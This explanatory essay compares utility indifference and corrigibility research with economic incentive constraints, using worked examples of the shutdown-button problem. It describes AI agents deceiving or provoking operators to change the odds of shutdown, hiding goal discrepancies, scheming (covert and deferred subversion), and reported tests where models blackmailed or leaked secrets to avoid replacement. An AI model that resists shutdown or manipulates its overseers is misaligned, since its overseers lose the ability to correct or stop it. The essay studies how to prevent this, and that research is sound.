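# Making an AI indifferent to shutdown, compared with incentive constraints in economics

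## The shutdown problem and the two kinds of incentive constraint

Utility indifference is a proposal from AI safety research for building an artificial agent that is indifferent to whether its operators switch it off. The designers add a compensating amount to the agent's goals, equal to what it would lose by being shut down, so that it gains nothing by resisting or provoking a shutdown. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the idea in 2010. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, works the idea out in a small mathematical model and shows where it fails.

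Economists have a similar theory called mechanism design. It studies how a principal (the party that delegates a task) can get an agent (the party that carries it out, with aims of its own) to act as intended when the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. A workable arrangement has to meet two conditions. The first, incentive compatibility, is that the agent must not gain by lying or departing from the plan. The second, participation, is that the agent must do at least as well as it would by refusing to take part. In both theories, the designer adjusts payoffs until an unwanted act no longer benefits the agent. How much further the similarity goes depends on the details, starting with why a machine would resist shutdown at all.

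### Why a goal-directed agent resists shutdown

An agent that maximizes expected utility has a utility function, U, that assigns a number to every possible outcome. It takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Such an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if U places no value on survival itself. For example, an agent that runs a factory and values only output will expect more output if it keeps running than if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to keep the power on. Soares and colleagues, drawing on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, hold that this is true for almost any U. The agent also has a reason to protect its goals, because it would stop working toward them if someone rewrote them.

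An agent that learns its makers meant to give it a different goal will still judge a proposed correction by the goal it has now. By that measure the correction is a loss, so the agent may have a reason to hide the discrepancy from its makers.

Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties to U for deceiving the programmers or blocking the off switch would leave the agent's original incentive in place. The agent would look for ways to influence its programmers that fall just outside the penalty's definition of deception, and they consider a system that runs such a search badly designed even if it finds nothing. They want a "corrigible" agent, one that never has this incentive and that tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. By their definition, a corrigible agent also does not manipulate or deceive its makers, repairs broken safety measures or at least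 reports them, and ensures that any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

Shutdown is the crudest way to correct an AI, which makes it a convenient test case. The shutdown button described below is a modelling device, which Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to build into a real system.

### The 2015 model and its five requirements

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone. The agent observes which they did and takes a second action, such as shutting down or carrying on. The agent knows how likely a press is after each first action. It can manipulate those odds by choosing a first action such as reassuring the programmers with a lie, cutting the wire or frightening them into a press. The agent plans backward, working out the best second action for each possible observation and then picking the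 first action with the highest expected utility.

Two utility functions go into the design. Normal utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may be flawed. Shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. The task is to combine them into one function U that meets five desiderata:

1. After a press, U gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
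3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N when nobody presses the button and gives the agent a fixed utility for shutting down when somebody does. Any amount greater than the utility of carrying on will get the agent to shut down after a press. But the exact amount still matters a great deal, because the agent also compares it with the value of the button never being pressed.

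Suppose running is worth 100 to the agent, and there is a 50 percent chance that the shutdown button is pressed if the agent leaves its operators alone. The agent could also give up 5 units of utility to deceive them, which cuts the chance of a press to 10 percent, or to provoke them, which raises it to 90 percent. Its expected utility then depends on the fixed shutdown payoff as follows.

| Fixed shutdown payoff | Leave operators alone | Deceive them | Provoke them |
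|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

The agent deceives when the shutdown payoff is 0 and provokes a press when it is 200. Soares and colleagues generalize both results. Their Theorem 1 shows that if a first action sacrifices some normal utility to make a press less likely, the agent prefers it to the harmless alternative whenever the shutdown payoff is below some threshold. Theorem 2 shows that the agent also prefers an action that sacrifices utility to make a press more likely, whenever the payoff is above some threshold. They consider this second failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press it.

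In the example, any payoff between the two thresholds, 88.75 and 101.25, keeps the agent honest. This range narrows as the agent loses less by manipulating. If it loses 1 unit by deceiving or provoking, instead of 5, the range is only 97.75 to 100.25. If it loses almost nothing, the payoff has to be almost exactly 100, the value of running.

Designers could set the shutdown payoff equal to the value of running, but they may not know that value when they build the agent, and it will change later. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. If running is now worth 1,000, a shutdown payoff of 100 is far too low, and the agent has a strong reason to keep its operators away from the button. If bad luck instead lowers the value of running below 100, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down.

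### Utility indifference and the correction term

Utility indifference replaces the fixed payoff with one that follows the agent's own expectations. If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N as before. If somebody does, U equals U_S plus a correction term f, which depends on the first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N given no press; a] − E[U_S given press; a]

Here E[U_N given no press; a] is the normal utility the agent expects after taking action a if the button is not pressed. The other expression is the shutdown utility it expects after the same action if the button is pressed.

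The first part of f is a bonus equal to what the agent would have obtained without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second part is a penalty equal to what the agent expects to gain from the shutdown itself, so that it has no reason to cause one. When running is worth 100 and shutdown 0, the bonus is 100, the penalty is 0, and f is 100. If U_S assigned 30 to a clean shutdown, the penalty would be 30 and f would fall to 70, so the total after a press would still be 100. After the lottery win, f would rise to 1,000, but this case requires a longer model than the three-step one, because an agent that acts and observes many times needs a separate correction for every possible history.

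The term f depends only on the first action, so by the time of the second action it is a constant added equally to every option and cannot change which option is best. After a press, the agent therefore chooses exactly as an agent with U_S alone would, and it shuts down (Theorem 3). This is also why the definition of f is not circular. Calculating f requires knowing what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, and U contains f, but f does not affect that choice.

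Theorem 4 is the central result. Work out the expected utility of a first action separately for the two cases. Without a press it is E[U_N given no press; a], by definition. With a press it is E[U_S given press; a] + f(a), and once the formula for f goes in, the two shutdown terms cancel and leave E[U_N given no press; a] again. Since both cases have the same value, the probability of a press drops out:

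E[U; a] = E[U_N given no press; a]

In the example, leaving the operators alone is worth 100 and deceiving or provoking them is worth 95, whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent leaves them alone. Unlike with the fixed payoff, this holds however small the difference between the two values becomes, because the agent will not give up even a thousandth of a unit of normal utility just to change the odds of a press.

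By Theorem 5, this agent chooses its first action exactly as an agent with U_N alone would if it believed the button would not be pressed. The actual agent can correctly put the chance of a press at 50 percent, but that estimate does not affect what it does.

That also causes the difficulties. The construction meets the first desideratum, and the fifth on a suitable reading of "otherwise". It fails the fourth because an agent that plans as though the button won't be pressed won't spend resources to keep its shutdown mechanism working (shutdown neglect). It does not fully secure the second and third because the agent may arrange for the button to be pressed after bad outcomes (managing the news). Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe the correction term as a finely tuned compensatory reward. They prove that it yields a weak form of obedience to shutdown requests, but only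 under strong assumptions, including that the agent can still shut down regardless of what it did at the first step. None of the earlier algorithms they reviewed met all of the 2015 criteria for corrigibility.

### What economists mean by a mechanism

"Compensatory" is a term economists use, and they have long studied how to pay people so that they have no reason to misbehave. The formal theory grew out of the arguments over socialism in the 1930s and 1940s. As Myerson (2007) recounts in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, economists could use price theory to show that free markets allocate goods efficiently under certain conditions, but not to rule out that a command economy could do equally well. Friedrich Hayek proposed comparing economic systems by how well they communicate information scattered among many people. Leonid Hurwicz formulated this idea mathematically,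 and in 1972 he added the question of whether people have any reason to pass their information on truthfully.

*Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) summarizes Hurwicz's 1960 definition of a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, the bids are the messages, and the rule determines the winner and the price. Outcomes often include transfers, which are payments from one party to another.

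Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, separates the mechanism from the people in it. The mechanism consists of the moves open to each participant and the physical outcomes that follow. The participants' preferences over those outcomes are part of the environment, along with their resources and technology, and the designer has to take them as given. A legislature, for example, can change the tax code but not how much taxpayers like money. In utility indifference, by contrast, the programmers write the agent's payoff function.

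Hurwicz also warned that rules do not enforce themselves. People may be able to make moves that the rules forbid, which he called illegal strategies, and the rules hold only if those moves are less attractive than the legal ones. An agent that cuts the wire to its shutdown button is using an illegal strategy in this sense. The 2015 model allows for this, because the agent's first action can be anything it is able to do.

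The principal may be unable to observe what the agent knows, such as its costs or ability, or what the agent does. Economists call the agent's private knowledge its type. Myerson uses the traditional names for the resulting problems. Adverse selection is the difficulty of getting people to report their types honestly, and moral hazard is the difficulty of getting them to act as agreed when nobody is watching. The 2015 shutdown model has no types, but in a later model, the off-switch game, the human has private knowledge of what they want.

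### The constraints, in one manager's wage

Myerson illustrates the constraints with a manager running a project that costs investors 100. The project returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds half the time if the manager is careful, but only a quarter of the time if the manager abuses the position to gain private benefits worth 30. The project is worth doing only with a careful manager, because the expected return is then 120. With a bad manager, the expected return is 60, and adding the private benefits brings the total to 90, which is less than the project costs. The investors can see whether the project succeeds but not how the manager behaves, so the manager's pay has to depend on the outcome. Say the manager receives a wage w after a success and forfeits a deposit of 50 after a failure.

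The incentive-compatibility constraint for hidden action requires that care pay at least as well as abuse:

0.5w − 0.5 × 50 ≥ 30 + 0.25w − 0.75 × 50

This works out to a wage of at least 70. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives the general form. Let e be the effort the principal wants, c(e) its cost to the agent, x the result, s(x) the pay for that result, and u the value the agent places on pay. Then, for every other effort level e′,

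E[u(s(x)) − c(e) given e] ≥ E[u(s(x)) − c(e′) given e′]

At a wage of exactly 70, the manager expects 10 from care and 10 from abuse, and so is indifferent between them. Economists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Holmström (1979) states this assumption in a footnote to *Moral hazard and observability*. A slightly higher wage makes it unnecessary.

The participation constraint concerns the manager's decision to take the job at all. It requires that the manager expect at least the value of the outside option, meaning whatever refusal would bring. Myerson sets this at zero, so the constraint is 0.5w − 25 ≥ 0, and any wage from 50 upward will do. The 70 already needed for good conduct covers it. If a rival employer offered a job with a net value of 20, the wage would have to rise to 90, and participation would then determine the pay. In Holmström's lecture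 the same condition reads

E[u(s(x)) − c(e) given e] ≥ Ū

where Ū is the utility the agent can get elsewhere.

In the basic model of effort, the agent ends up with no more than the outside option. Holmström's *Lecture Slides* (2016) explain that if the agent expected more than Ū, the principal could cut its utility by the same amount for every result and keep the difference without changing the incentives. Myerson's manager, by contrast, keeps a surplus of 10, because the investors can take no more than the deposit after a failure. Without a deposit, the wage for success would have to be 120. The manager would then expect 60 and the investors would lose 40 on average, so they would not fund the project.

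For hidden information, change one feature of the story. The chance of success now depends on talent instead of conduct: one half for a good manager and one quarter for a bad one, with no private benefits for either. Only the manager knows which type he or she is. The investors ask, fund the project if the answer is "good", and otherwise send the manager home with nothing gained or lost. In general, a mechanism that assigns outcome g(t) to the report t is incentive compatible if, for every true type t and every false report t′,

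E[u(g(t), t)] ≥ E[u(g(t′), t)]

With the deposit of 50, a bad manager who lies expects 0.25w − 37.5, which is zero or less if the wage is at most 150. A good manager who tells the truth expects 0.5w − 25, which is zero or more if the wage is at least 50. The wage of 70 satisfies both conditions. The good manager expects to gain 10 and the bad one would expect to lose 20 by lying, so both report honestly.

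Hurwicz's original definition was stricter than this when several people report at once. He required honesty to be each person's best policy whatever the others did. Much of the later literature requires only that honesty be best on average, given what each person believes about the others, which is easier to achieve.

Myerson also considers the case with no deposit. Any wage above the manager's normal cost of time then tempts the bad type, who has nothing to lose, to lie. Myerson's solution is to pay nothing extra, so that the manager fares the same whether or not the investors fund the project and has no reason to misreport. Of all the arrangements in these texts, this is the most like utility indifference, because it secures honesty by removing the agent's stake in the decision. It does badly in the first version of the story, where the manager's conduct matters, because with no wage and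 no deposit the manager gains nothing from care and 30 from abuse. Myerson concludes more generally that giving people a stake in an enterprise encourages them to look after it but also makes it harder for them to communicate honestly about it.

The revelation principle helps explain how economists could prove things about all possible arrangements at once. As Myerson states it, a designer can reproduce whatever people would do in equilibrium under any set of rules, including lying and evading, with a mechanism that asks for their types, recommends actions, and makes honesty and obedience their best policy. The new mechanism works out what each person would have reported and done under the old rules and recommends exactly that. Anyone who could gain by lying to it could therefore already have gained by changing strategy under the old rules. So if no incentive-compatible mechanism reaches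 some goal, no mechanism of any kind reaches it in equilibrium.

The wage of 70 and the correction term of 100 are calculated in much the same way. In each case, the designer works out what the agent would gain from the unwanted act and changes the agent's payoffs to remove that gain. Are these the same conditions under different names, and did economists already know how they fail?

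## The view that shutdown indifference restates a known incentive constraint

Some researchers would agree with this view, at least about AI safety in general. They argue that an AI system with its own aims and information its operators lack is an agent in the economist's sense, so economics already has a name and a theory for its misbehavior. Nobody seems to have published this argument about utility indifference in particular, although it takes only a few lines of algebra.

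### Scheming under older names

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, make the argument about scheming, AI researchers' term for when a system secretly pursues goals its operators don't share. They consider cases where a supervisor, either a person or a language model, divides a task among several models and combines their answers. The supervisor is the principal and the models are the agents.

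They hold that such arrangements have the two features that define a principal-agent problem, unequal information and conflicting goals. Information is unequal because each model has read material that the supervisor has not, and the reasoning it writes out may not reflect how it reached its answer. Checking every step could take longer than doing the task, which would defeat the purpose of delegating it. As evidence of conflicting goals, they cite simulated tests reported by Anthropic, in which models from all the developers tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

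Rauba and colleagues then take up two terms from the scheming literature. In "covert subversion", a model secretly works against its principal now. They say this is moral hazard, because the principal cannot see what the model does. In "deferred subversion", a model behaves well to win trust and access that it will exploit later. They classify this as adverse selection, because the model misrepresents its type (aligned or misaligned). They call both new labels unnecessary. Economists' remedies include closer monitoring and rewards tied to results when actions are hidden, and screening tests when types are hidden.

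Their worked example is set in a gold mine. A find is worth 2,000 to the employer and a poor result is worth 500. Hard work raises the chance of a find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the worker shirks and the employer expects 1,000. With a bonus of 100 for a find, the worker works hard and the employer expects about 1,433. The worker has no alternative to this job, so the example has an incentive-compatibility constraint but no participation constraint.

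Scheming fits the economic categories of adverse selection and moral hazard only loosely, as proponents of the comparison partly concede. Economists usually place adverse selection before the signing of a contract and moral hazard after it, but nobody signs a contract with a language model. The proponents suggest treating a model's public release as the equivalent moment. By that test, a model that behaves well to gain wider access is a case of adverse selection if it does so during testing, and of moral hazard if it does so a month later, in public use.

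They criticize the vocabulary of scheming and do not discuss utility indifference or the shutdown button. The closest thing to a criticism of indifference itself is in an online explanation of the 2015 paper, *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*. The guide presents the paper's results as straightforward consequences of expected utility maximization that do not depend on anything unique to shutdown. The economists' constraints are also consequences of expected utility maximization, so a reader could easily conclude that indifference and those constraints are the same.

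Other writers connect alignment as a whole to economics. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a review by Carlier and Davidson, describes both fields as concerned with how to get agents to try to do what we want. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design*, a 2026 post, offers economics and mechanism design as an alternative to starting from moral philosophy. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, by the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), builds a general theory of how to govern an AI agent whose abilities and objectives the designer cannot fully observe. According to *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*, a blog post about their work, the model uses only preferences, beliefs and incentives. Critics of borrowing from economics in this way reply that economic models leave out what makes shutdown hard.

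### Tampering with the button as a hidden action

Researchers who study AI shutdown already state their requirement in terms of incentives. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to its goals. Written as an inequality, this condition is very close to the constraint on Myerson's manager.

In Myerson's project, the manager's pay depends on a signal, the project's success, and the manager's conduct changes the probability of success. In the 2015 model, the corresponding signal is a press of the shutdown button. The agent's payoff depends on whether the button is pressed, and the agent can change the probability of a press by tampering. Tampering counts as a hidden action because the payoff depends on the press, not on what caused it.

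Let N be the value of running and S the agent's total payoff from shutdown, including any compensation. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is a probability p that someone presses it, and the agent expects

(1 − p)N + pS

Now suppose the agent can pay a cost c to make a press less likely by an amount d. It then expects

(1 − p + d)N + (p − d)S − c

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the agent's gain from tampering, d(N − S) − c. The agent has no reason to prevent a press as long as this is zero or less, which means that N − S is at most c/d. The same steps for an agent that pays c to make a press more likely by d show that S − N must also be at most c/d. Together, the two conditions are

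|N − S| ≤ c/d

If tampering lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and shifts the probability of shutdown by 0.2, the payoffs from running and shutdown can differ by up to 10 without giving the agent an incentive to tamper. When running is worth 100, any shutdown payoff from 90 to 110 is therefore enough. The designer doesn't need to know the original probability, p, because it cancels out.

The ratio c/d also sets the manager's wage. A manager who takes care gives up private benefits worth 30 and raises the chance of success by 0.25, so pay after a success must exceed pay after a failure by at least 30/0.25, or 120. A wage of 70 after a success and a forfeited deposit of 50 after a failure create exactly that gap. *AI Alignment as a Principal-Agent Problem* presents the textbook version for an agent who dislikes risk. Its incentive constraint reduces to the same ratio, but the gap is measured in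 the utility of pay instead of money.

However, the inequality is reversed. Myerson's investors want to encourage care, so the gap between the two payoffs must be large enough to make care worth the effort, whereas the designers of a shutdown button want to prevent tampering, so the gap must be small enough that tampering isn't worth the effort.

The formula also reproduces the thresholds of the 2015 model if c is the expected cost. In that model, manipulation reduces the agent's normal utility, which counts only if the agent keeps running. In the earlier example, deceiving the operators took 5 units of utility and left a 90 percent chance of running, so the expected cost was 4.5. Deception shifted the probability of a press by 0.4, and 4.5/0.4 is 11.25, which puts the lower threshold at 88.75. Provoking a press also took 5 units but left only a 10 percent chance of running, so the expected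 cost was 0.5 and the upper threshold is only 1.25 above 100. The range extends further below 100 than above it because an agent that provokes a press is usually shut down, and the lost utility then doesn't count.

As Soares and colleagues note in a footnote, the shutdown payoff has to get closer to the value of running as manipulation gets cheaper. With running worth 100 and a cost that the agent pays in either case, the range narrows like this:

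| Cost of tampering (c) | Shift in probability (d) | Largest safe gap (c/d) | Safe shutdown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 90 to 110 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 96 to 104 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 97.5 to 102.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 99.5 to 100.5 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | exactly 100 |

An agent usually has many ways to tamper, and the largest safe gap depends on the one that gives up the least utility for each percentage point it takes off the probability of a press. If the agent could only cut the wire, giving up 50 units of utility to prevent a press for certain, a gap of 50 would be safe. If it can also tell a lie that gives up 0.1 units and makes a press 5 percentage points less likely, the largest safe gap is 2. An employer can often estimate what a worker gives up by cheating, but the designers of a very capable AI may not be able to list the ways it could cheat, let alone estimate what it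 would give up for each.

If a designer knows nothing about c and d except that tampering always costs something, the only safe choice is to set S equal to N, as the correction term does. On this reading, utility indifference is the ordinary incentive constraint for hidden action, applied by a designer who cannot put a lower limit above zero on the cost of tampering. This is the best argument that the idea is a restatement, and it seems to be correct within the simple model.

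### Why participation gives only the lower bound

The correction term resembles a participation constraint, since it gives the agent what it would have had by carrying on. If shutdown is an offer that the agent can refuse by staying on, its outside option is the value of running, 100, and it accepts any offer of at least that much. If refusing instead takes 2 from its payoff and raises its chance of staying on by only 0.2, it accepts any offer of at least 90.

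The participation constraint sets only the lower end of the range. A shutdown payoff of 1,000 would satisfy it, but would also give the agent a strong reason to get itself shut down, much as an employee with a lavish severance package may try to get fired. The upper limit of 110 comes from a separate requirement that the agent must not gain by causing the shutdown button to be pressed.

In the economists' basic model of effort, the agent also ends up with exactly the outside option, but only because the principal keeps any excess. The designer of an AI saves no money by writing a smaller number into a utility function. The designer keeps the shutdown payoff down because a higher one might lead the agent to press its own shutdown button.

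Some economists doubt that participation needs a constraint of its own. *Participation Rights and Mechanism Design* (Faynzilberg 1997) argues that incentive compatibility already covers whatever it takes to persuade people to join. The paper distinguishes a right of exit, which lets a party decline to take part, from a right of entry, which lets a party force its involvement on others. A monopoly's customers normally have a right of exit because they can refuse to buy. They would have a right of entry only if the monopoly had to offer each of them something. According to the paper, the usual participation constraint gives every type of agent a right of entry, which generally makes the mechanism worse.

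His argument supports the translation into c and d. Once refusing to shut down is on the list of things the agent might do, the incentive constraint covers it, and a separate participation constraint adds nothing. His distinction also clarifies why the designers of a shutdown button compensate the agent: it may be able to stay in operation by what Hurwicz called an illegal strategy, even though they never meant to give it a right to do so. If they could enforce shutdown, they would not need to compensate it.

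### When the outside option is measured

Economists also distinguish participation constraints by when the agent can walk away. An ex ante constraint applies before the agent learns its type, an interim constraint applies once it knows its type, and an ex post constraint applies after the outcome is known.

Myerson's example of a manager shows why the timing matters. At a wage of 70 with a deposit of 50, a careful manager expects to gain 10 and is willing to sign. After a failure, the manager would much rather leave with the deposit than forfeit it. The contract works only because the manager hands the deposit over at the start. If managers could take it back after a failure, the contract would be no better than one without a deposit, and the investors would not fund the project.

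The interim case requires the version of the story in which success depends on talent. Suppose half of all managers are good, the wage is 90 and the deposit is still 50. A manager who signs before learning his type expects to gain 2.5, but one who already knows he is bad expects to lose 15 and refuses.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the success of utility indifference depends on the same question of timing. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system tries to maximize a human's reward without knowing exactly what the human values. It can learn from the human's instructions, including an instruction to shut down. Carey asks what happens if the programmers have made a mistake in the reward function.

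In Carey's model, the system can take a safe option worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. There is also a 10 percent chance that the system's reward function contains a sign error, which makes the loss of 50 look like a gain of 54. With this error, the system takes the risky option whatever the human recommends. The error and the bad case coincide 5 percent of the time, which lowers the human's expected reward by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the expected reward is negative overall.

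A shutdown button can fix this if the programmers hard-code the system to obey it. The human can then recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the system heads for the risky one, which gives the human an expected payoff of 0.9. But the button works only in certain states of the world, and the faulty system will avoid those states if it can. A large reward for shutdown doesn't help, because the system then shuts itself down even when its reward function is correct, and the human gets nothing.

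Carey then tries a simple version of utility indifference, in which the system receives as much for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on after reaching the button. This works if the detour around the button leaves the system even slightly worse off. It fails if the detour brings a small benefit, which Carey considers just as realistic, because the system might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources. In that case, no strategy gives the human a positive expected reward.

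In the running example, suppose carrying on from the button is worth 100 and the compensation is also 100. An agent at the button has no reason to resist. But if the detour is worth 100.1, the agent takes it and never reaches the button. The compensation matches the outside option at the button, but the agent had a better one at the start. This could not happen if the outside option stayed the same throughout, because what the agent expects at the start is an average of what it will get later, so compensation that was good enough at every later stage would also be good enough at the start.

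The formula for tampering covers this case if c can be negative. Here c is −0.1, because the detour raises the agent's payoff by 0.1. If there is a 50 percent chance of a press at the button, the detour reduces that chance by 0.5. To make the detour unattractive, the shutdown payoff must therefore exceed the payoff for running by at least 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which makes it at least 100.2. But an agent that reaches the button is then better off by at least 0.2 if someone presses it, and it will cause a press if doing so lowers its payoff by little or nothing. No single shutdown payoff can remove both the incentive to take the detour and the incentive to cause a press.

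The correction term in the 2015 paper has the same weakness, even though it varies with the agent's first action. The agent ignores the chance that the button will be pressed (Theorem 4), so it prefers a detour to a visit to the button if the detour is worth 100.1 and the visit 100. Carey and Everitt's proof of weak obedience rules out the detour by assuming that the agent and any subagents it builds keep the option of shutting down. The proof also assumes that the human stays vigilant, that the agent treats every instruction as possible, and that the agent loses nothing by being cautious.

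Carey also considers giving the system the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. This would keep it exactly indifferent, but it would then often have no single preferred action. The programmers could tell it to break ties by deferring to the human, but it would then defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, leaving little point in giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

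The constraint is familiar, but economists rarely have to satisfy it exactly. When a worker is indifferent between two actions, a slightly higher wage for one of them breaks the tie. Slightly raising the reward for shutdown would give the agent a reason to get its shutdown button pressed, and slightly lowering it would give the agent a reason to prevent that.

### Who cited whom

The idea of shutdown indifference does not appear to have come from economics. Soares and colleagues cite eight works, none of them on contracts or mechanism design. The closest is *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which they cite for the definition of a rational agent. Carey cites four works, all on AI.

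*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can disable its own off switch and a human who can press it. The 2017 version has a short section on principal-agent models, which compares the human to a company and the robot to an employee. It cites Steven Kerr's 1975 article on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another, Robert Gibbons on incentives in organizations, and Jean Tirole on incomplete contracts.

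Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that an employee has his or her own interests, whereas a robot is not inherently at odds with the people it works for. Conflict between the robot and those people arises because nobody can write a reward function that gives the right incentives in every situation. They compare this to the incompleteness of contracts, an idea that *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) later discussed at length. Elsewhere in the same review of related work, they describe the 2015 proposal to make agents indifferent to shutdown but don't connect it with the economics.

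In more recent work on shutdown, Thornley (2025) describes his approach as borrowing from philosophy and economics to do AI engineering, although he mainly borrows decision theory. Rauba and colleagues, who want AI researchers to use the economists' terms, in turn neglect earlier work on shutdown indifference. They cite Hurwicz, as well as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, but neither Armstrong nor the 2015 paper.

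None of this settles whether the ideas are equivalent, because people can arrive at the same condition separately. For example, a commenter on an online forum read that a series of workshops attended by mathematicians had failed to find a good solution to the shutdown problem. The commenter thought of one within minutes and learned only afterwards that it was very similar to Armstrong's utility indifference, with a known adjustment to stop the agent from managing the news.

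The commenter's version replaces the AI with a person, Bob, who is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If someone presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, his reward goes up by £10 to make up for the longer walk. Bob therefore has no reason to take the button from Alice or to press it himself. This is a contract with a clause for a change of orders, and it could appear in an economics textbook. The commenter also noticed that Bob would not give up a second to take a route that kept both destinations close, which is the shutdown neglect that Soares and colleagues had found in 2015.

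## The view that economic models leave out what makes shutdown hard

The case against relying on economics comes mostly from a debate about AI risk in general. In that debate, Stuart Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, argued that economists study agents whom courts and rivals keep in check, which may not be true of a powerful AI. Nobody in the debate discussed the shutdown button, and some of the objections matter less for indifference than for other uses of economics.

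### Hanson's challenge

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how people could gradually lose control of AI. AI systems would become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit or few complaints to the police, and these goals would drift away from what people want. Systems that seek influence would also tend to spread, until people could no longer recover from a failure. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this fear does not fit the large literature on agency problems.

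Hanson's argument is about agency rents, which are what an agent earns beyond the pay needed to hire it because others cannot see everything it knows and does. Myerson's manager, who expects to gain 10 from taking a job and nothing from refusing it, earns a rent of 10. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and other agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If an AI produced twice as much, its owners would then lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation but still gain overall. As Hanson reads him, Christiano's view requires losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up far worse off than before.

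Hanson knows of no support for this in the literature. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when, for example, principals see less of what agents know and do, results are noisier, or agents can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents those agents earn are still modest. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would do better with more capable ones, and he puts the burden of argument on anyone who says that AI is radically different.

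Christiano answered in the comments that these models also assume a perfectly rational principal. If the principal is less able than the agent, Christiano expects losses like those from hidden information, because a fact the principal cannot work out is much like one the agent has hidden. He also changed the example so that a neighboring king acquires much smarter advisers, which leaves the young monarch worse off because competition between the kingdoms forces him to leave more and more decisions to his own advisers.

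Hanson replied that models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent exist and do not show huge extra rents. When a commenter asked for examples, he linked to three papers, including *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions* (Chen and Zhao, 2013). The commenter answered that all three limited the agent's rationality or limited both parties equally, and that a further search had found no model of the kind Hanson described.

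### Agents that institutions cannot punish

Hanson's monarch reminded Armstrong of real child rulers. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, he mentions Edward V of England, whose protector, Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too.

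Armstrong argues that by looking only at economics, Hanson considers only situations in which strong institutions punish serious misconduct. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop AIs from abusing their position, which Armstrong does not think anyone can count on.

These examples show that an agent can gain far more from betrayal than in a typical economic model, where the worst an employee does is shirk or take private benefits. An adviser who deposes a king also ends the king's power to dismiss him, and the designers of a shutdown button are trying to prevent an AI from similarly ending their power to shut it down. The examples do not show that smarter agents are worse. As a commenter pointed out, Armstrong picked rulers who had lost their thrones, whereas the useful comparison is whether child rulers fall more often than adult ones. Hanson also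 answered that a few cases are hardly evidence about the average.

Economists had not missed this entirely, since Hurwicz allowed for illegal strategies, but deterring them usually takes someone to enforce the rules. Utility indifference changes the agent's preferences, so it needs no enforcer.

### What the 2020 review found

Carlier and Davidson reviewed the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), with comments from Hanson, Christiano and several economists. They conclude that existing models provide little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario or an older one, in which a single AI rapidly becomes far more capable than any human and pursues a badly specified goal. Christiano told them that his scenario does not require unusually high rents. AIs could earn ordinary rents, grow rich and influential, and leave people with a smaller share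 of control over the future. Economic models measure the rents but not what agents later do with them.

Carlier and Davidson list several difficulties and consider the gap in ability the most serious. They searched extensively and asked contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal's rationality is more limited than the agent's. One of these, *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (Zhao, 2008), allows either party to be unaware of some of the available actions. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could build such models but rarely need them for the questions they ask. A more typical subject is a firm that profits from its customers' mistakes.

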